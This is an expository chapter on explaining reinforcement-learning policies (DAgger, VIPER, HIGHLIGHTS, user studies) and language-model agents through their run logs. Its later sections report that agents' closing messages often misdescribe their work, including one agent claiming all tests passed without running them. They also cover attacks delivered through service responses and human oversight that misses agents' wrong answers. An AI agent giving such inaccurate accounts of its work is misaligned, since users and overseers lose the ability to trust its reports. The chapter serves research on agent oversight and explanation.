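The expert's runs contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because the expert makes few. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects the missing examples:

1. Let the expert act, record its action in each state, and train an imitator on the records.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the records.
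4. Train a new imitator on all the records, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the imitators satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + \text{constant}$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any single imitator of the permitted kind can achieve over the states collected in $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Where the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the run, $T$. Where one mistake is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the loss can again grow with the square of $T$. The junction where the robot has 12 units of charge left is an example of a fatal mistake, since no expert could get the robot to the charger once it had driven to the shelf.

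Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track floating in space. A simple linear controller learned to copy a person's steering from the screen image. Recording more of the person's laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike. DAgger added about one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a controller trained only on the expert's runs often got stuck against one. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where each guess affected only a small part of the next input. DAgger raised the share of correct characters in that task from 83.6% to 85.5%.

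DAgger suits the explanation of software agents because they can be queried about any state, as often as needed. However, it also trains the surrogate on some states that the agent never reaches and that only the surrogate's errors lead to. A small tree that uses branches on these states has fewer left for the agent's ordinary behaviour.

### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Their method, VIPER, pays more attention to states where a mistake is expensive. It gives each state the weight

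$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the return the policy expects from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is, as before, the return if it first takes action $a$. The weight is therefore the loss from the worst available action. At the robot's junction, turning left was worth 10 and turning right −17, so the weight is 27. In a corridor where the robot has plenty of charge and no parcel to collect, a step backwards wastes two moves, so the weight is 2.

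VIPER then works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy several times. In the first round this is the original neural network, and later it is the latest tree.
2. Record what the network would do in each state that comes up, and add this to the records from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the records, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a decision tree to the training set with CART, the standard algorithm mentioned earlier.
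5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best in tests.

An example by Bastani and colleagues shows why the weights are needed. A long corridor has a reward of 300 down a side turning near the left end and a reward of 299.5 at the right end. The best policy goes left and takes the turning. A surrogate that always goes left matches this policy in every state along the route except the one at the turning, so it earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns 299.5. Counting mismatched actions ranks the first surrogate far above the second, while measuring lost return ranks them correctly.

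These were the results in 2018:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| A simplified, one-player Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running with a simulated "half-cheetah" | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three returns are the highest possible. The Atari Pong results also show how return depends on tree size. VIPER needed 31 nodes to draw with the opponent on average, 127 to win by 20 points, and 769 to win by the full 21, so the last point took 642 more nodes. DAgger without the weights needed 127, 3,459 and 7,967 nodes to reach the same scores.

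The Pong network worked from the picture on the screen, while the tree received numbers such as the ball's position and speed. The tree could therefore copy the network's play without showing how the network found the ball.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because a computer can check them for safety more easily than it can check a neural network. Readability is a stricter requirement. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that deep VIPER trees aren't simulatable, meaning that people can't work through them by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but don't achieve the best possible performance for their size.

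### Same actions, same return or same places

Three different measures can all go by the name of fidelity when the target is a policy:

- **Actions:** how often the surrogate and the policy choose the same action in the same state. The result depends on whether the states come from the policy's runs or the surrogate's.
- **Return:** how close the surrogate's average return is to the policy's.
- **States visited:** how similar the two are in where they go and how often.

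If the surrogate matches every action in every state the policy can reach, it also matches the return and the states visited. Otherwise, it can score well on one measure and badly on another. In the earlier three-by-three grid, the robot's policy was "go right until the wall, then up". A surrogate that goes up until the wall and then right also reaches the charger in four moves, for the same return of 6. But it agrees with only two of the policy's four moves, and the two routes share only the first and last squares. A person who used the surrogate to decide where to stand could end up in the robot's way.

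Two policies can visit the same places and still take different actions. A guard robot that circles a building clockwise passes through the same positions, equally often, as one that circles it anticlockwise. If the state is just the position, the two robots take different actions at every step.

A tree can also match the network's return and still fail in rare cases. The 31-node tree for simplified Pong had a perfect average score over 50 games, but Bastani and colleagues then used a solver to find a permitted start from which it would lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network didn't fail in this case, so the two behaved differently despite their identical scores. The researchers repaired the tree by adding a node at the top that chooses a safer action when the ball starts near the edge. The tree then played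 better, but such a repair doesn't necessarily make a tree describe the network more accurately.

Decision trees remain the most common surrogates, accounting for 17 of the 34 works on surrogate policies that Saulières lists, but researchers also extract rules, graphs and programs. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn logical rules from records of an agent's runs. One of their agents drives a simulated car through a busy intersection and can speed up, slow down or do neither. According to the rules, for example, it speeds up only if no other vehicle is in the way.

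The "activation rate" measures agreement separately for each action, as the share of times the rules would also have produced the action when the agent took it. For the car, the rate was high for speeding up and slowing down but lower for doing neither, probably because the car keeps its speed in many different situations that no short rule describes. An overall agreement score would hide this difference. But the activation rate counts only the actions the agent took, so rules that allowed every action in every state would score 100%. The procedure that learns the rules discourages this because it also receives the actions the agent didn't take.

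Veronese and colleagues also compared rules extracted at different stages of training. The wording of the rules kept changing after the decisions they led to had largely settled. Two accounts of a policy can therefore look quite different yet be about equally faithful to its actions.

### Summaries made of selected moments

Instead of fitting a surrogate, somebody can show people a few clips of the agent at work. The best-known method for choosing the clips is HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give its measure of a state's importance as

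$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the gap between the best and worst actions. For a policy that always takes the action it values most, this is the same number as VIPER's weight. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent many times, picks the states with the largest gaps and shows each with a few steps before and after. One version skips states that closely resemble those already chosen. Another uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, which suits games such as Pacman, where some of the available actions are redundant and always have low values.

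Every clip shows something the agent really did, but the selection of clips can mislead. If the warehouse robot meets a low-charge junction on one step in a hundred, a five-clip summary could consist entirely of such junctions. A viewer would see a robot that is always about to run out of power and learn nothing about how it drives the rest of the time. The gaps are also the agent's own estimates. If it wrongly estimates that a dangerous shortcut is harmless, the gap there is small, and the summary leaves out a moment that a safety inspector needs to see.

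In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) tested how well such summaries help people choose between agents. They trained three agents to play Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. The agents' average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Seventy-four people compared the agents in pairs and said which was better. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, with five short clips per agent, struggled to identify the better agent. Some called the best agent "indecisive", probably because one clip showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs.

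The other participants saw clips from a method that runs two agents side by side, finds states where they would choose different actions and lets each continue for a few steps. It then shows the disagreements that led to the largest differences in value. These participants did significantly better on all three pairs. Two good agents may act alike in the most important states, so separate summaries can look the same even when the agents differ elsewhere. The same method could compare a policy with its surrogate to show where the surrogate goes wrong.

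In a second experiment, with 45 people and simulated cars, chance again affected the results. One car was rewarded for keeping its distance from others, but every clip in its HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show it in the bottom lane, and many viewers misjudged its priorities. Also by chance, the comparison clips showed another car with an empty lane ahead, which made it look less careful about distance than it was.

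Showing people an agent's ordinary moments isn't always better, since Septon and colleagues found that HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips of the agent's runs in Pacman, though it made no significant difference in a driving task. Common states appear most often in the random clips. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane, and some also saw charts of the agent's reward decomposition. The analysis included 159 people for Pacman and 127 for the driving task.

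Reward decomposition helped in both tasks, and adding HIGHLIGHTS to it brought no significant overall gain. The comparison gave reward decomposition an advantage, as Septon and colleagues partly acknowledge, because the charts showed almost exactly what participants were asked about. Participants who saw the charts also saw still images instead of videos, so two things changed at once.

Language models can turn many runs of an agent into a written summary. For *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 runs of an agent in a simple grid world into text and had a language model describe the agent's strategy. Six graduate students in reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. Counting partial matches as half, the model's summaries contained about 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted about 82% of the model's. They rejected,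 for example, the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls".

In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a HIGHLIGHTS video. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, they did about equally well with either kind, with no significant difference on any question. Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent made odd turns. The language model had only descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were guesses from behaviour. Readers can easily mistake them for a report of how the policy works.

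### Saliency maps read as causes

Atrey and colleagues object that researchers often read saliency maps for agents as showing causes, without testing the claim. For example, if the robot chooses its turns from a camera picture and a saliency map for its left turn highlights a sign on the wall, a researcher might conclude that the sign caused the turn.

To test whether the robot turns left because of the sign, an engineer could change only the sign in a simulator, by removing it, moving it to the other wall or replacing it with a blank one, and run the policy again. If the robot still turns left every time, the explanation is wrong, however bright the sign was on the map. An explanation such as "It follows the signs to the charger" describes whole runs rather than one action, so the engineer would have to move several signs and see where the robot ends up.

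Septon and colleagues also note that a saliency map shows which information a policy is sensitive to, but not how that information affects its choice, which laypeople find hard to work out. In an earlier experiment by Huber and colleagues, adding saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS videos did little to improve people's understanding, partly because details on a map are hard to follow in a video.

### Experiments with people

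In experiments on single predictions, researchers mostly asked people to anticipate one output. In experiments on agents, they have also asked about strategies and goals. In 2019, Anderson and colleagues compared several ways of explaining single actions to non-experts and, according to Septon and colleagues, found that reward decomposition contributed to their understanding. Admoni and colleagues cite a later paper by Anderson's group, among others, as evidence that people still struggle to form accurate mental models of agents, or ideas of how an agent behaves.

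An account of a policy can be shorter if it describes only how the policy differs from something the reader already knows. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* by asking participants to predict an agent's next move from a position in a 20-by-20 maze, with the help of a decision tree. A complete tree gave a move at every leaf, while a contrastive tree was marked "same as Alice" at some leaves. Participants had already memorised Alice's policy, which was to go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if something was in the way.

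The researchers varied the size of both kinds of tree. Small trees had three levels and four or five leaves, and large ones had five levels and nine or ten leaves. Each participant answered eight questions, four with each kind. Thirty-six of the 87 people failed the practice questions, which left 51.

| Sizes | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Which was faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
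| Both small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% | Complete |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference |
| Both large | 90% | 80% | Complete |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. People also rated small complete trees as easier than the contrastive alternative. A contrastive tree never did significantly better, even with about half as many leaves. The likely reason is that although "same as Alice" is short, the reader still has to recall Alice's rule and apply it.

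The result may not hold for much larger policies, where a complete tree would be unreadable. The maze policies were also random sets of rules, not trained ones, so they had no purpose that participants could have used to guess a move. Every tree matched its policy in at least 99% of sampled states. That was accurate enough for predicting single moves, but participants were not asked to predict a whole run.

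People tend to explain an agent's action by referring to a later action that depends on it. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analysed 240 explanations by 30 people who had watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II, and most followed this pattern. For example, someone might explain that a player puts up a building in order to train soldiers there later. The paper's method imitates this pattern, using a decision tree to represent the policy and a neural network to predict the later action. In a study with 90 people and three tasks, it led to better results than two other kinds of explanation.

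*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether people can tell what an agent is trying to do. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation, by choosing which of the four goals the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

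| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The two explanations that look ahead did best, but the reward forecast's lead came from a single goal. The forecast showed negative rewards only for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, so people could recognise that agent by the minus signs, and they did so about half the time. Their accuracy on the other three goals was close to chance. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for a given goal differed from those the network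 relied on.

The videos have an unfair advantage as explanations because they show what the agent goes on to do. Someone can see an agent chase ghosts and name its goal without learning how it chooses a move. Even so, people misidentified the goal almost half the time. They did worst on the agent that ate dots, which they often mistook for the one that hunted ghosts. Some of the errors may be due to the agents, which sometimes pursued their goals poorly.

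People's ratings poorly reflected what they had learned. They felt they understood the sentence about the next action much better than the reward forecast, but they did worse with the sentence. After seeing a saliency map, participants said they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, and about 24% of those 188 were right.

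## Explaining language-model agents from their runs

An agent built on a language model usually writes down its goal, whereas people who watched the Ms. Pacman agent had to guess its goal from its moves. A program runs the model in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, writes some reasoning, and requests a tool, such as a flight search. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer.

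Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move her to the cheapest flight on Friday. The agent looks up her booking, searches for flights, books one for $180 and tells her it has finished. If there was a $120 flight that day, she will want to know what went wrong.

The log of an agent's run lists events in order, in words that people can read, unlike the billions of arithmetic operations in an image classifier. The program records the tool requests and results, while the model writes the reasoning and the final message, so the log contains both a record of what the agent did and the agent's own account of it. It leaves out the calculations inside the model that produced each piece of text.

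### From single predictions to whole runs

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two settings for explanation. In the static setting, a system computes $y = f(x)$ and people want to know why one input led to one output. In the agentic setting, they want to understand a whole trajectory, because success or failure depends on the full sequence of steps. A model that computes in many internal steps still counts as static if people judge only its final prediction, so the same language model can belong to either setting.

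Chaduvula and colleagues then list what each family of methods explains in the static setting and what it would have to add for agents:

| Family | For one prediction | Also needed for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs drove the output | Why it chose this action over the others available |
| Attention analysis | Which words influenced the output | How attention shifts between planning, searching and acting |
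| Concepts, as in TCAV | Whether the model represents an idea | Goals, constraints and the purpose of a tool call |
| Internal mechanisms | Which parts of the model matter | How they interact with memory and tools |
| Written reasoning and logs | A rationale for one answer | Links from reasoning to action to result |
| Sources and evidence | What supports the output | Which evidence led to which action |
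| Counterfactuals | The smallest change to the input that alters the output | Other plans, tool calls or branches |
| Checks on faithfulness | Optional | Essential, for example by replaying the run |
| Interactive experiments | Not applicable | Tested changes to the state, tools or observations |

Most of the right-hand column describes work that researchers still have to do. The paper's experiment covers only feature attributions and logs.

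### Marking runs against a rubric

For the static half of the experiment, Chaduvula and colleagues trained two models to tell whether a job advertisement was for an IT job. They altered the advertisements slightly and checked whether the attributions still ranked the words in the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network. These figures measure stability rather than fidelity, because a method that always returned the same list of words would score 1 whatever the model did.

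The agents attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark TAU-bench Airline and 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench. They used o4-mini and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models from 2025. Another model, GPT-5, read each log without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked it against six rules. One rule was to keep a consistent picture of the situation, which an agent would break by trying to book a flight after a search had shown that it was full.

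These are the shares of airline runs that broke each rule:

| Problem | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent state tracking | 53% | 19% |
| Actions that don't fit the goal | 63% | 42% |
| Departing from the plan | 21% | 13% |
| Poor recovery from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 26% | 29% |
| Using a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

Inconsistent state tracking was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it, a relative difference of 49%.

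The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. If 19 runs failed, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time for any one rule, and about 15% of the time for at least one of six independent rules. The pattern also didn't appear on AssistantBench, where the problem occurred in 45% of the failed runs and in one of the two successful ones, but two successes are too few for a useful comparison.

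Chaduvula and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six marks and used SHAP to explain it. They conclude that attributions can show which problems matter across many runs but can't locate the failure in one. The failure to locate was almost inevitable, because the six marks don't record when anything happened. The SHAP scores also describe the logistic regression rather than the agent. A fairer test would have applied SHAP to the agent's choice of tool at a particular step.

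### From a broken rule to a cause

An engineer can use a rubric to find that the airline agent lost track of the date at step 4. This is a useful diagnosis of the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the mistake caused the failure, because a complicated booking could make an agent both lose track and fail for some other reason. The rubric also doesn't explain why the model wrote the wrong date. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly supports conclusions about correlation.

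Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can separate causes from coincidences by only reading finished logs. In one set of attacks on agents, about 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a service's response. But about 85% of all the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the first figure does not show that service responses are a weak point.

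They want researchers to restore the agent to a point in the middle of a run, change only the part of its history that supposedly mattered, and let it continue. Several methods do something similar. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step with a corrected version and reruns what follows. The step counts as a cause if at least one replacement turns failure into success. By this definition, one run can have several causes. If the airline agent misread a price and later booked without checking it, correcting either step could make the run succeed.

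*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent many times after each change, because the same agent can act differently each time. Shah points out that the agent usually decides on a damaging action before the step that carries it out. The $180 booking, for example, may only carry out a choice that the agent made while reading the search results. Shah tested the method on two artificial examples with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

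Researchers can also insert an error into a run themselves, so that they know what caused the failure, as with planted rules for classifiers. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs that its designers made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the cases where the outcome changed. However, the inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make by themselves.

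Reruns can mislead if the restored state differs slightly from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a simulated task at 24 points, restored several copies of each and let a fixed program continue. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference.

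A good rerun shows which step mattered. To learn why the model wrote that step, researchers still have to examine the model itself.

### Turning a log into an explanation

Most tools for analysing logs are for developers. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, wanted explanations for users. Their method works in four stages:

1. Split the request into separate requirements, such as "on Friday" and "the cheapest".
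2. At each step, have a language model judge whether the agent acts as if each requirement is settled, and whether the agent's own notes or a tool's results support that. Every judgement must point to a place in the log.
3. Use fixed rules to discard judgements with invalid pointers and to label any mismatch between behaviour and evidence.
4. Have a language model write a narrative from the resulting report, without adding anything to it.

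If the airline agent books the $180 flight without evidence that it is the cheapest, the label is "ungrounded". If the agent keeps looking after a search has identified the cheapest flight, the label is "missed external evidence".

Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 logs from three agents that answered questions. A person filled in the report by hand for 32 of the logs, and the method's reports matched 82% of the person's entries on average. When the researchers asked the same language model to fill in the whole report at once, it matched 6%. An entry counted as an error if it had one wrong detail, such as a pointer to the wrong evidence, so the model could have understood much more than 6% of the run. The method did worse, at 64%, on an agent whose logs mostly contained reasoning and no explicit tool calls.

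People gave 97% of the method's narratives a positive overall rating, compared with 31% of those that a model wrote directly from the log. They judged 46% of the direct narratives unfaithful to the log. When a language model and people rated the same set of direct narratives, the model was much more lenient, approving 83% while people approved 22%. Rubric results based only on a model's marks, such as Chaduvula and colleagues', could have a similar problem.

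"Faithful" here means true to the log. If the agent wrote that it chose a flight for its price, a faithful narrative can repeat this even if something else drove the choice. The written explanations tested earlier often didn't help an observer predict a model's answers, so an agent's stated reasons need separate evidence. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries of their models' reasoning, so users may not see those reasons in full. Vineis and colleagues didn't test whether their narratives helped readers understand or predict an agent.

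### What readers get from logs and summaries

A full log faithfully records an agent's actions but is often too long to read. The usual alternative is the agent's closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the logs of real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message made four claims. On average, the message referred to about one action in eleven.

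Any summary leaves things out, so what it keeps matters more than how much. Agents' messages resembled what they had done when they followed their plans, but tended to resemble the plans instead when they abandoned them. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although according to the log it had only searched through the test files and never run them.

A better summary would pick out the decisions that a user needs to check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, asked eight language models to find such decisions in 100 real coding sessions, and checked their answers against the users' later objections. Given the plain log, the models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1. Organising the log into linked pieces of evidence raised most models' scores, but the best score was only 0.52.

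A log can help people understand what an agent is doing, but reading it takes time and effort. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), groups of 20 people decided whether to approve an agent's next action. Those with a conventional display answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Those with a chronological log answered 77% correctly but took a median of 39 seconds and found the work much more demanding.

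A better layout can make a run easier to follow. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, showed 20 people parts of real coding runs, either as plain logs or as diagrams of linked steps. With the diagrams, people correctly answered 95% of questions about what had happened and why, in an average of 44 seconds. With the logs, they correctly answered 76%, in an average of 100 seconds. A log's order can be a problem as well as its length. *Atlas* (2026) notes that a reader who wants to compare two findings may have to search for them in distant parts of the log.

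People can understand a run and still miss a wrong result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In one task, the agent had to compare an aquarium's annual passes with its daily tickets. In six attempts it couldn't find the child's price and estimated one, and only three of the six users noticed.

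The researchers then tried shorter displays. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Several people accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. In the last study, a display that linked the list to the full log helped people find errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed (77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary log). They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary log).

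### Which older classes carry over

These methods are post-hoc, because they explain a run after it has happened. They are also model-agnostic in the sense that reading a log requires no access to a model's internals. However, each method works only on logs it can read, and *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) needed 45 different programs to convert coding agents' logs into a common form.

As with other agents, explanations of a single run need their own level between "local" and "global". Some explanations also cover thousands of runs. *Taxi* (2026) is a system for searching and grouping very large numbers of runs. Its results can be global in that they cover all the recorded runs, but they don't describe what the agent would do on new tasks.

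Counterfactuals work for an agent's run if someone changes a step and reruns the ones after it. Feature attributions need someone to choose the features first, such as words at one step or rubric marks for a whole run. Surrogates fit narratives of a run least well because a narrative doesn't predict the agent's next action, so researchers check its statements against the log instead.

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) introduces a taxonomy with 10 broad kinds of action, 46 subtypes and 120 finer categories. The taxonomy classifies what agents do rather than how people explain them, and the paper's tests support comparisons only at the level of the 10 broad kinds.

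None of the older schemes records who wrote the evidence behind an explanation. "The agent checked the fare" could be based on a search that the software logged, or only on the agent's statement that it had checked.
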